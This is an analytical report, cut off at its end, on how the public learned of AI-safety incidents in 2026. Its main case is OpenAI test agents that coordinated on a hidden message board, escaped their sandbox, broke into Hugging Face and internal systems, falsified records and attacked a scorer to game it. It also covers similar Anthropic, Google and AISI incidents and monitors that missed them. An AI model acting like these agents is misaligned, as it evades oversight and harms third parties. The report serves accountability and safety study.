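The number of signers rose in the days after the statement appeared on 28 July. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from late that day, has 1,134 signatures. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave the figure in its title a day later. By 2 August, Willison (2026) was quoting 1,324.

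We can't tell from the letter what proportion of staff think AI is dangerous, because the signers were self-selected from companies that employ many thousands of people. A colleague who didn't sign may have been less worried, found the request too weak, or never opened the email. The Decoder also found that the signers disagreed among themselves.

Signing doesn't seem to have required much courage, either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. If some people prefer anonymity even when they agree with their bosses, presumably far fewer would put their names to a statement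 that criticised a particular company's safeguards.

The letter shows that many people with inside access are willing to say publicly that the risk is real. That would surprise anyone who believed the companies' private safety work had the problem under control. But the letter is about what may happen as AI speeds up its own development. It doesn't assess current safeguards, which are what outsiders know least about.

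An ordinary survey of company staff would be better evidence. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) included AI company employees as one of five groups in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, but asked about the economy. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. The two figures are nearly the same, but very few of those workers can have worked at an AI company, and the question wasn't specifically about AI.

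### Why comparing groups doesn't isolate access

Suppose a survey found that 60% of company researchers and 30% of academics thought AI posed a serious risk. If 50% of the company researchers already thought so when they were hired, only 10 points of the 30-point gap would come from what happened after they joined. Colleagues, training and daily work with the models would explain some of those 10 points, so private evidence about safety would explain less than a third of the gap.

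Selection affects expert panels in a similar way. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. Any difference between the two groups may therefore partly reflect who agreed to participate.

Money and career concerns can also influence what employees say about risk, and not always in the same direction. Employees who hold shares gain if investors believe the technology is very powerful, but lose if regulators decide it is dangerous. Fear of dismissal probably discourages employees from criticising their employer, but in a company whose leaders talk openly about catastrophe, it might equally discourage those who doubt such warnings from saying so. Former employees have less to fear and have seen private evidence, but they may have left because they disagreed with the company.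 The four whom Field and colleagues interviewed also had mixed views on how clear the path to automated research was.

A better design would ask people the same questions before they joined a company and again a year later, or would show private evidence to a random subset of outsiders. Random assignment would come close to isolating the effect of access.

### Polls before and after a disclosure

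Repeated polls avoid some of these problems because similar samples of people answer the same question each time. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face is the obvious event to study. If bad news affects people as strongly as Slovic argued, worry should have risen afterwards. Altman, who presumably had better access to information than almost anyone, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios. Apparently, a vivid event can affect even someone who already knew about the risk in the abstract.

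The public's answers hardly changed on the closest thing to a before-and-after question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 March, found that 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, a Quinnipiac release with the same title put the figure at 53%, a difference well within sampling error. But a question about daily life is a poor measure of the breach's effect, because a person could learn of the breach, become much more worried about AI escaping control, and still expect the same from a chatbot at work.

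The trend in concern about extreme risk depends heavily on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had access to the same disclosures, so they either heard different news or interpreted it differently, and the amount of information companies release can't fully explain the difference. YouGov (2025) had also found concern rising between March and June 2025, a year before the breach, so a higher figure afterwards may only continue an older trend.

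Averages can hide this sort of movement. In the Rutgers University survey, overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, ending at 46%, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Over the same period, the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%.

Repeating an existing survey may still provide better evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked roughly 1,300 adults the same questions about AI in February and March and again from 16 June to 19 July. The second round ended two days before OpenAI's announcement, which makes it an unusually good baseline.

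## The Hugging Face intrusion and what outsiders knew on each date

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The public learned the details in stages between 16 July and the end of September. OpenAI's staff had also missed much of what happened, so secrecy explains only part of what outsiders didn't know.

### What each side knew, and when

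The middle column of the table relies mainly on two documents that OpenAI published on 26 August, a technical report and a blog post titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both were written after the event, so the column shows what OpenAI says its staff knew.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff knew | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | Nothing |
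| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the agents' activity. On-call staff advised that the test run need not stop. | Nothing |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They fixed the flaw they had found and resumed testing. | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Staff did not know that agents were breaking into Hugging Face. | Nothing, although Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. |
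| 16–17 July | Staff learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face and asked whether it affected OpenAI's data. | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face. Nobody had said whose it was. |
| 19–20 July | An alert on 19 July revealed agents at work in OpenAI's own systems. The next day, staff connected them with Hugging Face. | No change |
| 21 July | The investigation had just begun. | OpenAI's models were responsible and had been looking for answers to a test. |
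| 27–29 July | Staff had found a few other accounts that agents had used. | The dates of the attack, the other accounts, and the fact that one model was an internal prototype. |
| 5 August | Staff had traced the agents' messages back to May. | Agents had exchanged messages since May, and OpenAI had wrongly thought in early July that it had solved the problem. |
| 26 August | The technical report was complete, but a review of how staff had responded was not. | The observation in late May, the decision of 27 June, the number of agents, and a different motive. |

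The public learned of the intrusion only after it was over. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Hugging Face did not know which model the agent used, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open model running without restrictions. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent.

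A reader of these accounts would naturally have blamed criminals. So for five days, even well-informed outsiders probably misjudged the kind of risk involved. The intrusion looked like people misusing AI, but a leading company had lost control of its own models during a safety test.

OpenAI's staff had better information and made a similar mistake. On 17 July they contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and asked for help cancelling them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them while dealing with the intrusion, which Willison (2026) called his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The exchange suggests that OpenAI was not concealing its role before 20 July, since a company that knew it was responsible would have had little reason to contact Hugging Face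 in this way.

### How the public account changed

On 21 July, in its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the activity in OpenAI's own systems, which the team noticed six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught its models attacking another company. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) later reported that OpenAI had not known the activity was connected to the intrusion until it contacted Hugging Face, which made OpenAI's monitoring look worse than it had in the first statement.

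The number of agents also made the event look worse. Hugging Face had described a "swarm" and more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the public had no good count of the agents until 26 August. That day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 of those had joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety.

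Such behaviour can look rare or nearly universal, depending on which agents one counts. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority ever used the message board. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, however, over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI also quoted a few agents that saw the board, judged the attack unethical and stayed out of it.

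The reported motive also changed. In July, OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make it accept answers they had not obtained in the intended way. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, called the attack an elaborate cover-up.

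That raises more concern about deception, because a model that disguises its methods is harder to supervise than one that copies an answer. But Wijk and colleagues found that when the agents wrote about tampering with records, their target was always the automatic scorer, never a human reviewer. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

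Even on 26 August, OpenAI's documents gave different accounts of the agents' motive. The technical report still described agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The blog post also said this but added that most agents already had the right answer and were worried about the scorer.

The history of warnings looked worse as more information came out. The statement of 21 July mentioned no earlier trouble. On 5 August, two OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that agents had been leaving each other messages since May. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) notes that companies usually publish such information in a blog post or written report. People who did not attend had to rely on press accounts until a video appeared the next day.

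The reports of 26 August added the late-May observation and the decision of 27 June to what outsiders knew. Sabin (2026) summarised the reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writing that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post that they should have.

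A month later, the Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reported a warning that neither document had mentioned. It said two employees had raised concerns with executives months before the intrusion. In the passage quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the employees wrote that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems people report.

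Hindsight may make this look worse than it was. Employees of a large company probably send many warnings, and journalists look for the ones that came true. A general complaint about monitoring also differs from a report that particular agents had reached the internet. The late-May observation was more specific and is harder for OpenAI to explain.

Some corrections made the event look better. The intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest public model, and a more capable one that OpenAI's first statement called a "pre-release model". A week later, OpenAI explained that the more capable model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. This would have reassured anyone who feared that the model mainly responsible was about to be released. In August, however, OpenAI disclosed that a model related to Astra, its next model, had taken part in the later activity inside OpenAI's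 own systems.

Other corrections cleared companies that early reports had linked to the intrusion. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents had used a customer's unprotected application on Modal, a cloud computing service, but had not broken into Modal itself. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face clarified on 30 July that the creators of ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, had no part in how OpenAI ran it.

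The corrections about OpenAI's oversight were therefore unfavourable, while the favourable ones mostly concerned other companies or the models' release plans. Anyone who formed an opinion of that oversight on 21 July and then stopped following the story would have worried too little about it. OpenAI's staff had made the connection only the day before, so this does not show that the company shaped its first account to reassure people.

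### OpenAI's reassurances

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test to measure the models' full hacking ability. It argued that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour. In later experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. The standard ChatGPT set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside its task. OpenAI also wrote that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

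If these results hold up, someone who judges an ordinary ChatGPT session by what happened in July will overestimate the danger. They are less reassuring about tests on the scale OpenAI was running. Suppose 20,000 agents run at once and each has a 1% chance of trying to break out. About 200 will try. A hundredfold reduction brings the expected number down to 2, but the chance that at least one agent tries is still

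1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%,

if the agents act independently. In July they did not stay independent for long, because one agent's message soon attracted others.

The claim about monitoring has another weakness. For its review of past runs, OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitors' detection of the kinds of behaviour involved in this incident. If the current monitors have the same adjustments, their success on the July records is weaker evidence of how they would perform on unfamiliar behaviour.

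Outsiders could check very little of this. The paper and code for ExploitGym are public, so researchers could in principle test GPT-5.6 Sol on similar tasks with its normal safeguards in place, but they could not test the internal prototype responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI has restricted access to it.

Reassurances that involved another company were easier to trust, because that company could have contradicted them. Modal confirmed that its platform was intact, and JFrog, whose software the agents used to reach the internet, confirmed that the flaw OpenAI reported had been fixed. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and found no tampering with the public models on its site. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent issued destructive commands to cloud services only as simulations. As the victim, Hugging Face had no obvious reason to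 make the attacker look careful.

OpenAI's statement that the event did not affect its customers' data lacked that kind of support. It rested on OpenAI's investigation and on advisers the company had hired, including the security firm CrowdStrike. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe as the intrusion at Hugging Face. Eight days later, its staff described how agents had taken administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own research machines. The July statement may have referred only to other companies' systems, but readers had no way to tell.

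Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The blog post partly filled the first gap with short excerpts from the models. The employees' reasoning matters more for judging the company, because without knowing what was behind the decision of 27 June, outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff misread the evidence or felt pressure to keep the tests running.

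### How much METR and Redwood could see

Wijk and colleagues had much better access than other outsiders. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, read about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol for free.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. Both sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. Most were about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later activity in OpenAI's systems, and whether the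 behaviour belonged to a wider pattern.

The investigation is therefore good evidence on the number of agents and their motive, but it neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's account of the May warnings or its claims about production safeguards. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication. A reader who noticed only that OpenAI and two independent groups had published on the same day might have assumed the groups had checked everything.

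OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the work. It also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some edits in response. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. One redaction they noted concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the internal prototype. Outsiders cannot verify that OpenAI removed nothing else important, but the investigators' statement is some evidence of it, because they had seen the removed text and the agreement let them signal an important omission.

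The investigators originally planned to spend two days on site, but they made two further visits and substantially revised their findings after each. The first set of about 285 records came from a search for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to miss agents that had used the message board without attacking anyone. A report based only on those records could have had the same selection problem as Enke's participants, who saw mostly the numbers that agreed with them. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records from a broader search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

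The investigators could not run the internal prototype or search OpenAI's systems directly. The agents had falsified small passages in at least 7% of the records. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the agents' point of view too readily, and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The approximate counts are probably more reliable than the accounts of what individual agents were thinking.

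### Why outsiders did not know

Between 11 and 19 July, OpenAI did not know that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so outsiders did not know either. A duty to report incidents would have made no difference then, but better monitoring might have. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that he was not sure why leading AI companies didn't analyse their agents' logs, which he regarded as basic practice.

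In May, June and early July, OpenAI had evidence of trouble but did not connect it. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board. But the leaders who handled the security incident that OpenAI opened on 5 July, after the outage, did not know that the board existed or that the agents' communication mattered. They fixed the immediate flaw, and within two days of tests resuming, the agents were exchanging messages again. If a regulator had asked those leaders in the first week of July whether agents were cooperating without permission, they might well have honestly answered no. To learn more, an outsider would have needed the raw observations or access to the team that made them.

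On 20 July, OpenAI learned that its models were responsible and had to decide what to publish. It announced their responsibility within a day, but other facts took much longer to come out. Staff found out on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service, and the public learned of it 31 days later. The public learned of the 27 June decision 60 days after it was made. OpenAI did not understand the significance of either event at the time, but after making the connection it still took 37 days to publish its full report.

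Outsiders were impatient for details during those weeks. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, who wanted far more information so that others could learn from the event. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Delangue asked OpenAI on 25 July to release details for others in the industry to study.

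Some delay was reasonable. Software makers needed time to fix the flaws the agents had found, and hasty accounts contained mistakes, as Hugging Face's corrections and the investigators' revisions show. Those reasons apply less to the late-May observation and the decision of 27 June, which OpenAI could have described in a sentence without revealing the agents' methods.

OpenAI's prompt announcement on 21 July is also weak evidence of what it would do if nobody outside were affected. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence. OpenAI could not have counted on staying anonymous. By contrast, when staff discovered in early July that agents had taken control of an internal service, OpenAI told the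 software's maker about the flaw but did not tell the public. That compromise became public a month later as part of the Hugging Face story, and there is no way to know whether OpenAI would otherwise have disclosed it.

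## Other incidents found late, leaked or revealed in court

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face on 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and by mid-September the public had learned of incidents involving Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute. Other private facts about AI companies have come out because a journalist, an employee or someone suing the company obtained them. Most of this news was worse than the earlier public record suggested. But bad news is more likely to come out than good news, which limits what anyone can infer from it about what is still private.

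### Anthropic's search of its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, dates the earliest incidents to April. The public therefore learned of them three to four months after they happened, but only six days after Anthropic found them.

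Anthropic tried to contact all three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. Without the search, these incidents might well have stayed unknown, because nobody who could have complained or talked to a journalist knew about them.

The original search, which relied on AI agents, missed one incident. In August, Anthropic staff were gathering transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did during a run, for an independent review by METR. They found a set the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Infosecurity Magazine dates its disclosure to 9 September, more than seven months after the event.

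Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported that the search found the same four incidents and nothing similar or worse.

This is good news, but a search that finds four known incidents could still miss others. The result is quite compatible with a search that misses one incident in five, which would find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A search that misses half would find all four only about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the wider search, which makes them a fairly easy test.

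Anthropic also came to see the incidents as more serious. In July, it considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which models do not behave as their developers intend. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, and they appeared to believe it. In September, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied on Claude's stated beliefs.

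In July, Anthropic stressed that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real. When researchers later re-ran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on, which made the original result less reassuring than it had looked.

Anthropic still found no sign that the models had coordinated with one another or tried to hide their actions. But someone who read only the July post would have worried too little about the models' behaviour. System cards would not have corrected this, because they had described only milder forms of the behaviour. Anthropic's own tests before release had not shown that the problem was this severe.

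Members of Congress asked Anthropic for more information and did not get all of it. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, they called the company's unwillingness to provide it "deeply concerning". They also noted that the April incident went undetected for about three months and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

### One testing firm, four companies

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking abilities for several companies. OpenAI (2026) wrote that Irregular told it on 29 July about an incident involving OpenAI's models, which OpenAI disclosed on 4 August. Meta acknowledged a similar case in a statement that Cybersecurity Docket reproduced in *Meta*.

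Google, the last of the four, confirmed three incidents from May on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had uncovered them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Accounts differ on when Google learned of them. Irregular told Axios that it notified the relevant companies in late July, but 凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's article, says Irregular told Google in May. Depending on which is right, Google kept the incidents private for about seven weeks or about four months.

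Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google did not disclose the incidents because it did not regard them as misalignment. Whether the public heard about them therefore depended on Google's own definition of a reportable event. Google said Gemini had mistaken the real companies for part of the test and had stopped each time it realised the mistake. That may be a fair reading, but Anthropic had also been encouraged when one of its models stopped, and later experiments suggested that model had stopped by luck.

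According to disclosure theory, outsiders should have suspected Google once three rivals had disclosed similar incidents. 凤凰网 noted that people did wonder over the summer whether Google had any. Their suspicion was right, but they could not have known whether Google was keeping something private, had searched and found nothing, or had not searched.

Irregular said that the incidents at all four companies were part of the same issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) distinguishes four companies separately losing control of their models, which would reveal something about AI capabilities, from one faulty test environment, which reveals more about how companies manage a supplier. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that one incident involved several of its customers, so some of the announcements may overlap.

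In the earlier example of careful and careless companies, one accident multiplied the odds of carelessness by five. Four unrelated accidents would multiply the odds that the whole industry is careless by 625, but four accidents with a single cause would be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Someone who read each announcement as a separate failure could have become far too worried.

The shared cause isn't entirely reassuring, though, because it explains how the models got internet access but not what they did with it. Anthropic's incidents began in January and Google's took place in May, which also suggests that the fault went unnoticed for a long time. Few outsiders could have known that four leading companies depended on the same supplier for such tests.

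The timing of the announcements could also mislead people about when the incidents happened. They happened in January, April and May, but the public learned of them between late July and mid-September. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported a further batch in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* on 16 September, when OpenAI was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Anyone who dated the incidents by the news would have seen a quiet first half of the year and then a sudden increase. At least part of that increase came from companies looking harder for incidents.

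### How quickly the UK institute disclosed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found and disclosed an incident much faster. Between 25 and 28 July, models in one of its cybersecurity tests took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Unlike in Irregular's tests, the institute had allowed internet access on purpose. Its security team noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August and the public on 4 August, a week after finding out.

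AISI's *Incident Report* also gives the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, so outsiders can calculate an incident rate. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The remaining 44 runs had none.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the institute had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to finish within the rules. The institute found no resulting harm, but wrote that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on an alert human.

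The institute sells no models, so it had less to lose commercially than a company would. But it was admitting a mistake in its own test, which is embarrassing for a body whose job is testing. The bigger difference from the other cases is probably that the institute noticed unusual traffic while the test was still running, whereas Anthropic had to go back through old records.

### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

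Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. On 14 August 2026, in its second risk report, it disclosed that these filters had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, so the public learned of it about 15 months after it began. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

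The logging of suspicious requests was off as well, so Anthropic had no alerts to review. Instead, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors and staff had typed. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from people whose job was to attack the model, and 62 came from others. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

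The gap also made an earlier published judgment wrong. In February, Anthropic rated the relevant risk as very low without considering the contractor platforms. It now rates the risk at that time as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, calls this change a quiet retroactive downgrade. Anthropic did not know about the problem when it published the February report, but outsiders who trusted that report underestimated the risk by Anthropic's later standard. Anthropic added that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

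The Next Web also described a second problem on the same platforms. In April, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors were using models they had not been assigned, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes, but it had been open for several weeks. The outsider could have gone to the press instead.

Another incident is still hidden. Anthropic asked a Claude model with access to internal documents to review a draft of the risk report, and published the model's criticisms. One was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment. Outsiders know this incident exists but can't tell whether the details would make them more or less worried.

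### Leaks, insiders and lawsuits

Companies did not choose to reveal the next group of cases. In the best-known early example, The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

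Executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023. They didn't tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government. As with Google's incidents, a company had privately decided that the news wasn't important enough to make public. Outsiders learned from the story that a leading developer could keep a security breach quiet for more than a year.

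In August 2025, Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Outsiders could already test Meta's chatbots, but they couldn't tell from a bad answer whether the chatbot had malfunctioned or had followed company rules, which permitted some of those answers.

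On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally left information about Mythos, an unreleased model, in an unsecured data store. Anthropic published a system card for the preview version of Mythos twelve days later, so the leak mainly made news of the model's capabilities public sooner. It revealed more about how Anthropic handled its documents. In *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week*, Shazhaev (2026) put the leak at 3,000 files and noted that the company also accidentally released the internal logic of Claude Code, its programming tool, at about the same time. Fortune pointed out that larger firms, including Google, have made similar mistakes, and that AI coding tools make exposed files easier to find.

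Insiders differ from other sources because they decide what is worth revealing. The New York Times investigation of September 2026, for example, revealed warnings that two OpenAI employees had given executives before the Hugging Face intrusion. Employees who thought the monitoring was adequate had little reason to contact a reporter.

Lawsuits can reveal documents that nobody would have volunteered. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and a transcript became public in late 2025. He confirmed that in 2023, shortly before OpenAI's independent board members dismissed Sam Altman, he had sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Outsiders who rely on a company's descriptions of its safeguards have reason to care about such an accusation. But it came from one executive, relied heavily on material from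 a colleague, and provides little direct evidence of how dangerous the models were.

A court case can also reveal evidence in a company's favour. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that its systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but no one had intervened. OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, a figure it had no reason to publish before the lawsuit. Both sides picked numbers that helped their case, and outsiders can't tell from either number how the safeguards perform for other users.

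### Which secrets come out

No survey measured what outsiders expected, so the table compares each case with what the public record suggested beforehand. It includes one piece of safety work that became public later. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

| Case | Who revealed it | Delay after the event | Compared with the earlier public record |
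|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of OpenAI's internal messages | The New York Times | More than a year | Worse |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Reuters, from an internal document | Unknown | Worse |
| Sutskever's memo | Court testimony | About two years | Worse, but about management |
| Flagged messages in the Raine case | The family's lawsuit | Months | Disputed |
| Anthropic's unreleased model | Fortune, after an accidental leak | Unknown | More capable, with little bearing on safeguards |
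| Anthropic's missing filters | Anthropic | 15 months from the start | Worse, though with no clear misuse |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic | Up to four months | Worse |
| Anthropic's January incident | Anthropic | More than seven months | Worse |
| No further incidents in 481 million transcripts | Anthropic | Weeks | Better |
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's test | AISI | 7 to 10 days | Worse |
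| Google's three incidents | The Wall Street Journal | About four months | Worse |
| One cause behind four companies' incidents | The Next Web and Irregular | Weeks after the first reports | Better |
| Anthropic's pause in training | Anthropic | Weeks | Better |

Eight of the thirteen cases were worse than the public record suggested and three were better. This doesn't show that most private information about AI safety is bad, because a hidden failure can have a victim, an angry employee or a plaintiff who may make it public, while a safeguard that works has no such people to reveal it. Even the good news in the table came out because something had gone wrong. Anthropic would probably not have searched 481 million transcripts, or told anyone about the pause, without the earlier incidents.

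The size of this bias matters more than the count. With eight bad cases and three good ones, the estimated share of private information that is bad would be about 73% if bad news were as likely to surface as good news, 47% if it were three times as likely, and 21% if it were ten times as likely. Nobody knows the true ratio. Thirteen cases are also too few for a precise estimate, and the count depends on how they are divided. For example, treating Anthropic's four incidents as one case would remove a row from the bad side.

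The table is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out failures that a company never noticed or kept secret. The cases therefore give a minimum number of failures, but they can't show what share of private information is bad.

The delays are misleading for a similar reason. Suppose five incidents happen on the same day and become public after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 30 months. After a year, an outsider would know about four of them and calculate an average delay of less than four months, when the true average is nine. The longest delays in the table are more than a year, and there may be longer ones that nobody outside has been able to measure.

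Press coverage of an accidental leak is selective, even though nobody picked the leaked files for being damning. A reporter with 3,000 files has to choose what to write about, and an unreleased model makes a better story than a routine security review. AISI's 122 runs and Anthropic's 481 million transcripts are more useful because they include all the occasions when nothing happened. Outsiders can't check either count, though METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the company's four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the periods when they occurred.

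## What reviewers concluded after seeing private evidence

If missing information distorts outsiders' estimates of AI risk, outsiders who get that information should change their estimates. Several times since October 2025, METR has reviewed Anthropic's published judgments about the danger from its models. For each review, METR reads a fuller version of the judgment along with other private material, then publishes its own verdict on the same question. These reviews are the closest thing to a direct test of whether secrecy misleads people.

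METR's reviews are not a proper test of how private evidence changes a reviewer's judgment, because METR generally gives one verdict based on everything it has seen, not one before access and another after. METR might have agreed with Anthropic without seeing the private evidence, so its agreement doesn't show that the evidence was reassuring. The informative passages are those where METR said that private material affected its view, or where the public and private versions of a claim differ.

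### Two reviews of sabotage risk

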